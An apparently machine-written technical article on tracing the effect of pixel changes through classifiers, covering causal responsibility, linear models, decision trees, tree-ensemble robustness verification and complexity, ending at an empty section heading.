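# Tracing the effect of an input change through an interpretable classifier, and how this gets harder as the classifier grows

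## What it means to trace a change from input to output

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed set, such as the ten digits. Tracing an input change means working out what happens to the result when someone alters part of the image, such as a single pixel. A person can do this by hand if the classifier is very small. As the classifier grows, a computer can still find the new result quickly, but the calculation becomes too long for anyone to read. Related questions, such as whether any small change would alter the label, can also become very hard to answer.

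A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A 28-by-28 image is therefore a list of 784 numbers. The classifier uses this list to compute a score, also called a logit, for each label, and returns the label with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Suppose an image gets 7.2 for "3", 6.9 for "8" and less for every other digit, so that the margin is 0.3. A pixel change that adds 0.2 to the score for "8" and leaves the other scores alone changes the scores but not the label, which is still "3". Anyone who claims that a pixel matters therefore has to specify whether they mean that it affects the score or the label.

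### A system open to perfect experiments

Training sets a classifier's parameters, the numbers it uses to calculate scores from an image. These stay fixed after training, so the same image always produces the same scores unless the designers built in some randomness. An experimenter can set pixel 300 to any value, leave the other 783 pixels alone and run the classifier again. Only that pixel differs between the two runs, so it accounts for the whole difference in the output. A doctor can't test a treatment this way, because no patient goes through the same illness both with and without it.

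In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) supplied the vocabulary that researchers now apply to classifiers. They describe a system as a set of variables, with a structural equation for each variable whose value depends on others. Like an assignment statement in a program, the equation computes the variable on the left from those on the right. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. Effects therefore travel in only one direction, so setting a pixel alters the scores but overwriting a score doesn't change the pixels.

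A classifier's equations are the program itself, whereas the equations used to model a forest fire or an illness are a hypothesis about the world. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) therefore needs only one piece of causal knowledge for its calculations, that the inputs cause the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines a counterfactual query as the question of what the output would have been, given the observed input and output, if one variable had taken another value and all other external factors were held fixed.

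### Four tasks that grow at different rates

A person who wants to know "what this pixel does" may have any of four tasks in mind.

- Prediction: pixel 300 goes from 12 to 200. What are the new scores and the new label?
- Search: find some change, within a stated limit, that flips the label.
- Proof: show that no change within that limit flips the label.
- Explanation of the route: say which intermediate steps carried the effect of the change to the output.

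Prediction takes one forward pass, meaning one complete run of the model. A bigger model makes the run longer, but prediction still requires no search. Finding a change that flips the output, or proving that none exists, can involve many candidates. Our 784-pixel image allows 199,920 changes to a single pixel (784 positions, 255 other values for each), and a computer can try them all. It allows about 20 billion changes to exactly two pixels and about 1.3 quadrillion to exactly three. A search can stop at the first flip, perhaps very early, but a proof that no flip exists has to rule out every candidate. Trial and error does this one candidate at a time, but some models have a form that lets a mathematician rule out nearly all of them at once.

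Explaining the route is hard for a different reason. The forward pass computes every intermediate value, so we can record all of them. But for a large network, that record contains millions of calculations, and someone has to find a shorter account that is still true.

A classifier can be large in one sense and small in another. It can have many inputs, which increases the number of possible changes to trace, or many operations, which increases the computation needed for one run. It can also have many parameters, which are the values set during training, or great depth, which means many steps must happen in sequence between input and output. For example, a network that slides the same small filter across an image performs many operations with few parameters, while a large decision tree has many parameters but uses only a handful on any one input.

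Interactions between inputs matter at least as much as any of these. Two inputs interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, show what happens when a designer rations them. They predicted deaths from pneumonia using 46 facts about each patient, and began with an additive model:

score = constant + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + f46(x46)

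When the score is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, changing x1 moves the score by the new value of f1 minus the old one, whatever the values of the other 45 inputs. The final model also has terms that depend on two inputs together. Tracing a change to an input in one of these terms requires knowing the value of the other input too. Forty-six inputs form 1,035 possible pairs, of which the final model used 10. The pixels of a 28-by-28 image form 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples, and an ordinary neural network is not limited to pairs.

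### Causes and degrees of responsibility

Besides predicting what a change will do, people want to know which pixels caused a given label. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) treats the classifier as a causal model with two layers. One layer has a variable for each pixel, and the other has a single output variable whose equation is the entire classifier. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) simplifies each pixel variable to two values, 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a preset masking value covers it. The output is 1 if the label is the same as for the full image.

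A pixel value is a counterfactual cause of the label if changing it alone changes the label. Lawyers know this as the "but-for" test. It misses cases in which two things would each have been enough, and Halpern and Pearl's notion of an actual cause exists largely to catch them. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, reduce that notion to a short test for a single pixel p. The pixel is a cause of the label if there is a set of other pixels such that

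1. masking that set, or any part of it, leaves the label as it was, and
2. masking that set together with p changes the label.

The set is a contingency, a change of circumstances under which p becomes decisive. If the set can be empty, p is a counterfactual cause.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure a variable's responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before that variable becomes decisive. A variable that is not a cause has responsibility 0. In their election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, every supporter was decisive and has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

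The smallest useful example for a classifier has two pixels, each on (1) or off (0), and the function f = min(1, x1 + x2). The output is the sum of the pixels, capped at 1, so once one pixel is on, turning on the other doesn't change it. The function min(x1, x2) has no such redundancy.

| x1 | x2 | min(1, x1 + x2) | min(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
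| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both pixels are on, switching off either one alone leaves the output of min(1, x1 + x2) at 1. Neither pixel is therefore a counterfactual cause, and a person who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. But switching off both changes the output to 0, so each pixel is an actual cause, with switching off the other as its contingency. That contingency changes one pixel, so k = 1 and each pixel has responsibility 1/2. Under min(x1, x2), switching off either pixel alone changes the output to 0, so each has responsibility 1.

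Tracing a change takes more checking as the number of inputs grows. In *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, Bertossi (2026) takes a classifier with four binary inputs that returns 0 for the input (1, 0, 0, 1). Flipping the first value changes the label, so that value has responsibility 1. Flipping the second value alone doesn't change the label, and neither does flipping the third and fourth together, but flipping all three does. The second value therefore has responsibility 1/3, provided that it can't change the label when flipped with fewer other values, which someone has to check. Bertossi notes that this analysis needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, but that computing responsibility is intractable in general, even when every input is binary.

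The score of 1/2 depends on which definition of cause is used. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened the rules so that a contingency may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. Under those rules, neither pixel in min(1, x1 + x2) is a cause by itself. The two together are the cause, and each is part of it. In 2021 Chockler and colleagues kept the 2005 definition because they wanted causes that are single pixels. The 2026 paper by Chockler and colleagues uses "responsibility" in a different sense. It defines a pixel's "sufficient responsibility" as 1 divided by the size of the smallest set that contains the pixel, keeps the label when everything else is masked, and includes no unneeded pixels. On that measure each pixel scores 1 under min(1, x1 + x2), where it can keep the label by itself, and 1/2 under min(x1,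 x2), where it needs the other pixel. The older measure gives the reverse. The table is the same under every definition, but a responsibility score summarizes many interventions, so a reader needs to know which definition it uses.

Both versions treat the inside of the classifier as a single step, so neither is much use for tracing the route a change takes. Halpern's example of lightning and a dropped match carries over directly. A small network computes min(1, x1 + x2) through three intermediate units: A is on when only x1 is on, B when only x2 is on, and C when both are. The output is on if any unit is. With both pixels on, only C is active. If we hold A and B at their actual value of 0 and switch x1 off, C goes off and the output falls to 0. So x1 is now a cause in its own right, even under the stricter rules of 2015. The table of inputs and outputs is the same as before, and only the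 mechanism differs. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every possible image and still have different routes, and changing pixels alone can't distinguish them.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Caruana and colleagues took their pneumonia problem from a mid-1990s project to decide which patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. One method tested in that project produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of the general population. Without hospital treatment their risk is much higher, so a model that recommended home treatment because of their low death rate would have put them in danger.

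When Caruana and colleagues trained their own model on 9,847 patients from one of that project's datasets, the same pattern appeared as a visible term. Changing the asthma input from 1 to 0 makes the term raise the predicted risk. This is an exact description of the model that anyone can verify, but it is badly wrong as a claim about patients. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) calls the difference in output when a feature goes from absent to present, with all others held constant, the "model intervention effect", and warns that it does not indicate real-life causation unless extra conditions hold.

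*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* distinguishes a feature's true value in the world from the number fed into the algorithm by giving each its own variable. Normally the true value determines the input. An intervention on the input breaks that link and leaves the patient unchanged. The two values can differ widely. In the pneumonia data, the heart-rate input was 0 for 91% of patients, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. An experimenter can still set the input to 80 and get a definite answer, but the training data contained no record of that kind.

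Tracing is still useful here. The project's neural networks were more accurate than its rules, and its researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need fixing. In the additive model, the trace shows the effect of the asthma term. An expert who knows about intensive care can recognise that the model should not behave this way, and delete the term or redraw its curve.

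### Whether pixels are independent of one another

The short test for a pixel's causal role assumes that masking one pixel leaves all the others unchanged. In 2024 Chockler and Halpern questioned whether this assumption is always safe. They call a set of variables causally independent if setting some of them does not affect the values of the rest. In their counterexample, two pixels both have power, but the first turns the second off when it lights up. A classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is lit. If the power to the first pixel is cut, the second comes on, so the label stays the same and the but-for test finds no cause, even though the first pixel made the image active. They concluded that there may well be causal connections between pixels in an image, that none of the existing approaches to explanation seemed to deal with them, and that good explanations would need to.

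In the journal paper of June 2026, Chockler and colleagues, whose tool ReX looks for small sets of pixels that suffice for a label, instead defend pixel independence as an accurate description of images and "not just a convenient approximation". They argue that a classifier operates on data, not on the things the data depict. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated because the world that produced the picture is orderly, but covering some pixels does not change the others; it only breaks the correlation. They point to photographs overlaid with random patches of colour. Each is a valid input, and the uncovered pixels are unchanged.

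The reply seems right if the question is what a given classifier does when one number in its input changes. The coupling in the 2024 example comes from the device that makes the image, before the classifier receives a list of numbers. The worry still applies to questions about the scene. If someone moves a lamp, thousands of pixels change together, and the result may not match the sum of single-pixel experiments. The 2026 paper also makes an exception for models that claim to learn causes and not just correlations, such as concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then derive the label from them. Treating variables as independent in those models might give inaccurate results. Breaking correlations also creates the same problem as with the heart rate of 80. A masked photograph may resemble nothing in the training data, so the classifier's response to it can be a poor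 guide to its behaviour on ordinary pictures.

### Size as well as type

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued against dividing classifiers into transparent kinds, such as linear models and decision trees, and opaque kinds, such as neural networks. He distinguished three things that people mean by transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the prediction. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it settles on a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its models by the same three properties and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

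Lipton's argument about simulatability is mostly about size. What counts as a reasonable time is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that reasonable limits differ by only a few orders of magnitude. A linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The network with units A, B and C is small enough to work through mentally, but a linear classifier that sorts 784-pixel images into ten digits needs 7,840 multiplications per image, each simple arithmetic. Experiments are needed to determine how well people manage such work.

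Decomposability can fail even in a small model. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Tracing a change through that weight is simple arithmetic either way, but interpreting the weight requires knowing which other inputs the model includes.

Lipton also noticed that a model's size can mean two things. In a decision tree, the total number of nodes may grow much faster than the length of the path that any one input follows from root to leaf. A full tree in which every path has 20 yes-or-no tests contains 1,048,575 tests in total. Anyone could follow a single image through this tree in a few minutes, even though nobody could take in the whole tree.

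## Exact calculation in linear classifiers, decision trees and tree ensembles

For a linear classifier or a single decision tree, a person can work out the effect of any given pixel change with simple arithmetic. A computer can also find the smallest change that flips the label, or prove that no small change does, without trying candidates one by one. For a tree ensemble, which adds up or averages the outputs of many trees, the effect of a given change is still easy to calculate, but there is no such shortcut for finding the smallest change that flips the label or proving that no small change does.

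### One pixel in a linear classifier

A linear classifier has a weight for every combination of pixel and label. To get the score for "3", it multiplies each pixel's value by that pixel's weight for "3", adds up the results and adds a constant. The score for "8" uses the same pixel values with different weights. Subtracting the second score from the first gives the margin between the two labels:

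margin = c + u1·x1 + u2·x2 + … + u784·x784

Here x1 to x784 are the pixel values, now on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and c is the difference between the two constants. Each u is a weight difference, the pixel's weight for "3" minus its weight for "8". If pixel p changes by an amount d, every other term in the sum stays as it was, so

change in margin = (weight difference at p) × d

As in the purely additive pneumonia model, the other inputs don't affect the calculation, so a given change to pixel p has the same effect for every image.

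Suppose a classifier labels an image "3" with a margin of 1.2 over "8". The change that lowers the margin most is to turn a pixel black if its weight difference is positive and white if it is negative. Pixel 300 has a value of 0.9 and a weight difference of 1.0, so turning it black lowers the margin by 0.9, to 0.3, and the label is still "3". Pixel 412 is black and has a weight difference of −0.5, so turning it white lowers the margin by 0.5. Changing both lowers the margin by 1.4, to −0.2, so "8" has the higher score.

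To find the smallest set of pixels that flips the label, we calculate the largest drop in the margin that each pixel can cause, sort the pixels by that drop, and add up the drops from the largest down until their sum exceeds the margin. Because the effects add, no three pixels can lower the margin by more than the three largest drops combined. One sort and a short sum therefore cover all 1.3 quadrillion ways of changing exactly three pixels. If pixel 300 has the largest drop in our image, no single pixel can turn this "3" into an "8", because that drop is 0.9 and the margin is 1.2.

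With ten labels, we have to repeat the calculation for each of the nine other labels, because the one with the closest score isn't always the easiest to reach. The label "5" might trail "3" by 2.0, but if changing one pixel can shift the margin between them by 2.5, that pixel alone is enough to change the predicted label to "5".

### Many small changes at once

Suppose that every pixel may change, but only by 0.05, which is about 13 of the 255 steps between black and white. If the weight differences have an average size of 0.1, the average pixel can lower the margin by only 0.005. All 784 pixels together can lower it by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92, more than three times the margin of 1.2 in our example. Moving every pixel by four steps would be enough to remove that margin. These totals are upper limits, because a pixel that is already black can't get any darker.

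The margin shifts by the full 3.92 only if every pixel changes in the direction that counts against the current label. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel. With 784 weight differences of size 0.1, random changes of 0.05 typically shift the margin by about 0.14, which is 1/28 of the worst case. A linear classifier can therefore cope well with ordinary camera noise and still fail on a deliberate pattern of the same strength.

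Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to account for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. If n inputs each move by ε and the weights have average size m, the score shifts by εmn. With the same limit on each pixel, the total shift therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested it on logistic regression, a linear classifier for two labels that converts its score into a probability. They trained the classifier to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, and its error rate was 1.6%. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the error rate rose to 99%. For a linear model, this is exactly the most damaging change possible when each pixel can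 move by at most 0.25. A change of 0.25 is not tiny, but they point out that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

Geometrically, the images on which the two scores are equal form a flat boundary. An image's distance from this boundary is the margin divided by the length of the list of weight differences (the square root of the sum of their squares). *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) concludes that small adversarial changes are possible whenever the score is much smaller than this length. If all 784 weight differences in our example have size 0.1, the length is 2.8 and the image is about 0.43 from the boundary, compared with a distance of 28 between an all-black image and an all-white one.

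Some linear classifiers are less fragile, since large margins and small weights can let them withstand the worst pattern. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes experiments in which linear classifiers did not always suffer from adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues also claimed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found substantial departures from linearity even within a small change to the input, with more in the adversarial direction than in random ones. So the sum is exact for linear models but doesn't fully account for how networks respond to a change.

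### Following a path through a decision tree

A decision tree compares one input with a threshold at each branching point and has a label at each leaf. If the path for an image never tests the changed pixel, the image reaches the same leaf and the change has no effect. If the path does test the pixel, the change can affect the label only if it moves the value across the threshold. For example, if a test separates values below 128 from the rest, a pixel at 100 can take any value from 0 to 127 without changing the result of the test. Crossing the threshold sends the image down another branch, but that branch may lead to a leaf with the same label.

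Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, gives a small tree that uses a person's age and body mass index (BMI). The tree returns "yes" for people under 18 with a BMI of at least 30, for people from 18 up to 40 with a BMI of at least 27, and for people aged 40 or over with a BMI of at least 25. A 42-year-old with a BMI of 28 gets "yes". Changing the age to 20 crosses the threshold at 40 but doesn't change the answer, while changing it to 17 gives "no". The effect of a change in age depends on where the thresholds are and on the person's BMI, whereas in a linear model a change of one year would have the same effect on everyone's score.

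*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) finds the smallest change that flips the answer by treating each leaf as a box. The conditions on the way to a leaf confine each input to an interval, and together these intervals form a box in the space of all inputs. For every leaf with a different label, the method calculates how far each input would have to move to enter its interval, which is zero for inputs already inside. The largest of these movements is the size of the change needed to reach that leaf, and the method picks the leaf for which that size is smallest. In Darwiche's tree, the inputs that get "no" fill three boxes. The distances to these boxes from an age of 42 and a BMI of 28 are as follows.

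| Box with the answer "no" | Move in age | Move in BMI | Larger move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or over, BMI under 25 | 0 | just over 3 | just over 3 |
| 18 to under 40, BMI under 27 | just over 2 | just over 1 | just over 2 |
| Under 18, BMI under 30 | just over 24 | 0 | just over 24 |

The smallest change that flips the answer therefore lowers age to just under 40 and BMI to just under 27. Neither change alone would flip the answer.

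Which change is smallest depends on how we measure it. If we count the inputs that change and ignore how far they move, the middle row becomes the worst option, because it needs two changes and the others need one. The boxes make this measure just as easy to compute, since we only have to count the inputs that lie outside each box's intervals. We can therefore easily check a single tree for few-pixel robustness, the property that no change to at most t pixels of a given image alters its classification.

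Chen and colleagues show that the method can run in time proportional to the number of nodes in the tree. If the nearest leaf with another label is further away than the permitted change, the method also proves, without extra computation, that no permitted change can flip the label.

### One-pixel tests of decision trees

In *TA3*, Jin and Chen (2024) tested how changing a single pixel affects decision trees that classify images. They trained trees of depth 2, 4, 6 and 8 on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They then looked for a pixel and a new value that would produce a wrong label, using an evolutionary search, which tries a set of candidate changes and combines the better ones to make new candidates.

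On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the more accurate each of the four trees was, the more often the search changed its label. On Fashion-MNIST, the ranking by accuracy differed slightly from the ranking by how often the label changed. Some label changes corrected a mistake that the tree had made on the original image, though none did on MNIST. Excluding these corrections altered the ranking by label changes on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

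Jin and Chen found the opposite pattern when they trained four Fashion-MNIST trees that differed in how many features the training procedure could consider. Accuracy rose from 53.9% to 69.3% across the four, and so did the share of predictions for which the search found no one-pixel change that altered the result. The two comparisons show that accuracy and resistance to one-pixel changes don't always rise together, but with only four trees in each, they don't establish a general rule about how the two are related.

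Jin and Chen's trees are also harder to trace because they test 15 principal components of each image instead of raw pixels. Each component is a weighted sum of all the pixels, so changing one pixel can shift all 15 inputs and alter several comparisons along the path. We can still trace the change exactly by multiplying it by the pixel's weight in each component and then following the path with the new values. But we can no longer rule out a pixel just because the path never tests it. In a tree of depth 8 that tested raw pixels, each path would test at most eight of the 784 pixels, and only those could change an image's classification on their own.

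A failed evolutionary search also proves nothing, though for an MNIST image a computer could simply have tried all 199,920 single-pixel changes.

### Conditions on the path that make no difference

A tree's path lists the comparisons that led to its label, but it is an imperfect explanation because it can include conditions that made no difference. For example, the function min(1, x1 + x2) again, which returns 1 if x1 or x2 is on, can be written as a tree that tests x1 first and returns 1 if x1 is on. Otherwise it tests x2 and returns 1 if x2 is on and 0 if it is off. When x1 is off and x2 is on, the path includes the condition that x1 is off, although the tree would also return 1 if x1 were on.

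The input x1 = 0, x2 = 1 follows a path with two conditions, one on each pixel, but x2 = 1 alone is a sufficient reason for the classification. A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the classification whatever the other inputs are. Changing x1 to 1 therefore changes the path but not the output, even though the path for the original input includes a condition on x1.

A path can also leave out important information. When both pixels are on, the path contains only the condition x1 = 1, so you can't tell from it that x2 would keep the output at 1 if x1 were turned off.

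Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, give a less artificial example, a tree trained on positions in tic-tac-toe. One input follows a path with five conditions, two of which are sufficient for the prediction. They show this by listing all eight combinations of the other three inputs, which all lead to the same prediction. Changing either of the two that matter can flip it. They think most people could not spot the pair by looking at the tree, and they cite a proof that the gap between the number of conditions on the path and the number that are sufficient can be as wide as the number of inputs allows. For instance, if the "or" example is extended to a tree that tests 100 pixels in order and returns 1 at the first one that is on, an image with only the last pixel on follows a path with 100 conditions, of which the last alone is sufficient.

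Redundant conditions are common in practice. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) examined trees built with widely used tools and found that, for a significant number of datasets, most paths had at least one. In some trees, these paths covered as much as 98% of all possible inputs. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found the same with several learning algorithms and in a wide range of published trees. They also proved that for some functions every decision tree must have redundant paths, so better training can't always remove them. In an example tree in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), the share of redundant features on a path ranged from zero to 60%.

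Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that even models considered interpretable need explaining. For a tree, a computer can do this efficiently by trying to drop the conditions on the input's path one at a time. It keeps a condition only if dropping it would let some input reach a leaf with another label. The remaining conditions form a sufficient reason with nothing superfluous in it. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev see this as a good argument for continuing to use such models, since the explanations come with a guarantee and are quick to compute.

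They also extend the argument to decision lists, which are chains of "if … else if …" rules. Explaining an answer by the conditions of the rule that fired can be a worse mistake than explaining it by a tree's path. The conditions on a tree's path are always sufficient for the answer, even if some are unnecessary, but the conditions of the rule that fired may not be sufficient. In one of their examples, the second rule returns 0 when x2, x4 and x6 are all 1, but if x1 and x3 are also 1, the first rule fires instead and returns 1. An explanation of why the answer was 0 therefore has to include why the first rule did not fire.

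The opposing view, which Marques-Silva and Ignatiev attribute to Cynthia Rudin and Christoph Molnar, is that an interpretable model is its own explanation. There is a good case for reading a tree's full path. The path is never false, because any input that meets all its conditions gets the same label. It also records what the tree did. A tree that tested x2 first would compute the same "or" function, but its path for x1 = 0, x2 = 1 would have only one condition. The sufficient reason is x2 = 1 for both trees, so an engineer can't use it to tell which comparisons took place or where to look for a faulty threshold. Sufficient reasons are not always unique either. When both pixels are on, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 are each a sufficient reason, and reporting only one hides the other.

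The evidence of redundancy is strong, but what people conclude from it depends on what they want from an explanation. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva say that decision trees are not interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. The path is the right answer for someone who wants the route from input to output, but it can badly mislead someone who wants to know which inputs the label depended on. A computed sufficient reason is better for that purpose.

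### Adding up many trees

Single trees tend to fit their training data too closely, so practitioners often combine many of them. A random forest trains each tree on a different random part of the data and averages their outputs. Gradient boosting trains the trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds their outputs. The leaves now contain numbers instead of labels. With two possible labels, the sign of the total determines the label.

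Predicting the effect of one given change is still easy. Only trees whose current path tests the pixel can change their output, so we rerun those and add up the differences. Suppose the total is −0.2 and three trees test the pixel on their current paths. If changing the pixel changes their outputs by +0.4, −0.1 and 0, the new total is +0.1 and the label flips. Running an entire ensemble of 100 trees of depth 6 takes at most 600 comparisons.

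Searching for a change that flips the label is much harder. In a single tree we look for the nearest leaf with a different label, but in an ensemble the label depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) point out in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* that a full tree of depth d has 2^d leaves, so B such trees have 2^(d × B) combinations. For 100 trees of depth 6 that is 2^600, a number with 181 digits. Each tree is still readable, but reading the trees separately doesn't show which combinations an input can reach or what their outputs add up to.

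Many combinations of leaves can never occur, because a combination is possible only if all its boxes overlap. In Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's example, one tree reaches a certain leaf only if x is at most 0, and another reaches a certain leaf only if x is greater than 5. No input can reach both leaves, so only three of the four combinations are possible. A verification program can save a great deal of work by discarding impossible combinations early.

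Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used a program called VoTE to measure how much this helps. They trained random forests to predict whether two simulated vehicles would collide, using only six inputs. One set of forests was trained on clean data and another on data with random noise added. For each of 3,000 test cases, VoTE checked whether changing the inputs by up to 0.05 each could change the prediction.

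| Depth | Trees | Seconds, clean training data | Seconds, noisy training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 56 | 209 |
| 10 | 25 | 286 | 904 |
| 15 | 20 | 273 | 2,779 |
| 15 | 25 | 1,651 | 12,833 |
| 20 | 20 | 367 | 7,640 |
| 20 | 25 | 2,520 | 53,387 |

Adding five trees made the check take four to seven times as long, and the slowest check took almost 15 hours. Forests trained on clean data were quicker to check, probably because many of their branches stopped short of the maximum depth. For 20-tree forests trained on clean data, increasing the depth from 10 to 20 raised accuracy from 90.4% to 94.2% but lowered the share of test cases that no permitted change could flip from 48.9% to 29.5%. This resembles Jin and Chen's result on MNIST, and it comes from exhaustive checking rather than a search that might miss some changes.

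Chen and colleagues give an upper bound on the time an exact check takes. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d inputs, the time grows no faster than the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d. An exact check can therefore be feasible when there are only a few trees or a few inputs, which is not the case for an image classifier with hundreds of trees and 784 pixels. In general the problem is NP-complete, so no fast method is known that works for all cases.

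To show that an image is safe, we only need to guarantee that the total for the worst combination stays on the right side of zero, without calculating it exactly. Chen and colleagues compute such a guarantee by merging trees in small groups and adding up the worst case for each group. For an ensemble of 200 trees trained on MNIST to resist small changes, they proved that 78% of the test images kept their correct label under any change of up to 0.2 per pixel. This took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with around 10 minutes for an exact method.

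Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, instead search the most promising combinations first and maintain upper and lower limits on the worst total throughout, so a user can stop at any time and still have a valid range. Some cases need no search. In their example, three small trees use age, height and BMI to classify a person aged 60 with a height of 180 and a BMI of 21. If each value can move by less than 5, only one leaf in each tree is within reach, so the output can't change.

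### Sensitivity to a chosen input

All these checks start from a particular input, but a designer may also want to know whether any image exists for which pixel 300 makes a large difference. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) call an ensemble sensitive to a chosen set of features if two inputs exist that differ only on those features, by no more than a set amount, and get outputs that differ by more than a set threshold. They are mainly concerned with fairness, where the chosen feature might be a person's sex or race, but the definition applies equally to a pixel.

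In a linear classifier, calculating the effect of changing a pixel takes one multiplication, because the same change has the same effect on every image. In a single tree, we can compare pairs of leaves to find two with sufficiently different outputs whose boxes overlap on every input except the chosen one. A tree with 1,000 leaves has about half a million pairs. In an ensemble, the chosen pixel may affect dozens of trees, by amounts that depend on which branches the other pixels select. To find an image on which those amounts add up to a large change, a program has to choose compatible leaves in all the trees at once. Naik and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Ahmad, Tayal, Gupta and Akshay that deciding whether an ensemble is sensitive in this way is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the large family called NP.

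NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so only measurements can show how often real ensembles are difficult. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, warns against assuming that such problems are always intractable in practice. One example given there is the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which can take exponential time but hardly ever does.

Naik and colleagues solve a harder version of the problem by measuring how much of the input space is sensitive, where earlier programs only looked for a single sensitive pair. Thresholds divide the space into a finite number of regions, and every input within a region gets the same output. Their smallest example has two trees and two inputs, with thresholds at 3 and 4 for the first input and at 2 and 3 for the second, which makes nine regions. When the second input is below 2, moving the first from between 3 and 4 to below 3 changes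 the output from −15 to 70. If we require crossing one threshold of the first input to change the output by more than 80, these two regions qualify and the other seven don't.

Their program, XCount, splits the task into smaller ones, each covering a pair of neighbouring intervals of the chosen input. For each pair, it removes the unreachable branches, subtracts the two versions of each tree and adds up the differences. A region can appear in more than one of these smaller tasks, so XCount uses random sampling to estimate the total without counting any region twice. Naik and colleagues prove that the user can set the accuracy in advance. In their experiments, each estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count.

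The tests of XCount covered 3,194 instances from ten datasets, including MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The ensembles had 10 to 100 trees with depths from 3 to 6, and each instance concerned one chosen input crossing one threshold. XCount was limited to 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per instance.

| Method | Instances solved | Average time in seconds, with each failure counted as 3,600 |
|---|---|---|
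| XCount | 1,552 | 1,937 |
| Ganak (exact general-purpose counter) | 721 | 2,901 |
| ApproxMC (approximate general-purpose counter) | 579 | 3,005 |
| One decision diagram for the whole ensemble | 153 | 3,428 |

XCount solved more than twice as many instances as the next best method. On the instances that Ganak also solved, 99% of XCount's counts were within 10% of the exact figure. These were the easier instances, and for the rest a user has to rely on the proof. In a separate study of models that predict income from census data, Naik and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on extra splits during training reduced the number of sensitive regions with little effect on accuracy. A designer therefore has some control over how much of the input space is sensitive.

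Even so, XCount failed to finish 1,642 of the 3,194 instances, slightly more than half. The difficulty grew with the number of distinct comparisons in the ensemble. Above 400 comparisons, XCount solved fewer than half of the instances, and the largest MNIST ensemble had 4,597.

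## Proofs of how hard each question becomes

When XCount runs out of time on an ensemble, the cause could be a weakness in the program or a difficulty that no program can avoid. Complexity theory helps to tell these apart by studying how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, whatever program does the work. Testing every single-pixel change to a given image is easy for every kind of classifier. Problems become hard when many pixels may change together, or when a claim has to hold for every possible setting of the other pixels.

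Most of the proofs concern images whose pixels are either on or off, and classifiers with two labels, 0 and 1. Even then, a 784-pixel image has 2^784 possible versions, a number with 237 digits, so no computer could check them all.

### Classes of problems

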